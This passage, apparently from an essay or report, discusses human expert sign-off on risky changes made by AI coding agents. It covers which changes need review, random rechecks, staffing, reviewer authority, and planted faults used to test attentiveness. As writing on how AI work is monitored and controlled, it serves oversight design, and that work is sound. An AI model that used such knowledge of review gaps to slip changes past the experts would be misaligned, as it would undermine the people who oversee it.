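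Expert sign-off would suit payment code, permissions, deletion of customer data, drug dose calculations and the tests that decide whether a model is safe to release. It would waste experts' time on typo fixes or anything else the company can easily undo. The agents' permissions, automated checks and ordinary review have to protect the rest.

To check its risk ranking, the company could apply the cytology rule and have experts recheck a random tenth of the other 475 changes. At 30 minutes each, the rechecks would take about 24 hours a week. This would require 1.2 more experts, for a total of 3.7.

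The experts also need the authority to refuse sign-off and protected time to review, because a manager who can overrule them or shorten their two-hour review will be tempted to do so before a deadline. Planted faults can show whether the experts are still reading carefully.

The least certain assumption is that experts catch faults AI reviewers miss. Suppose the company gives its experts 100 real faults that got past both the agents and an automated reviewer. If they find 40, the rule is probably worth the experts' time for dangerous changes. If they find 5, the company would do better to spend that time on tighter limits and better tests.
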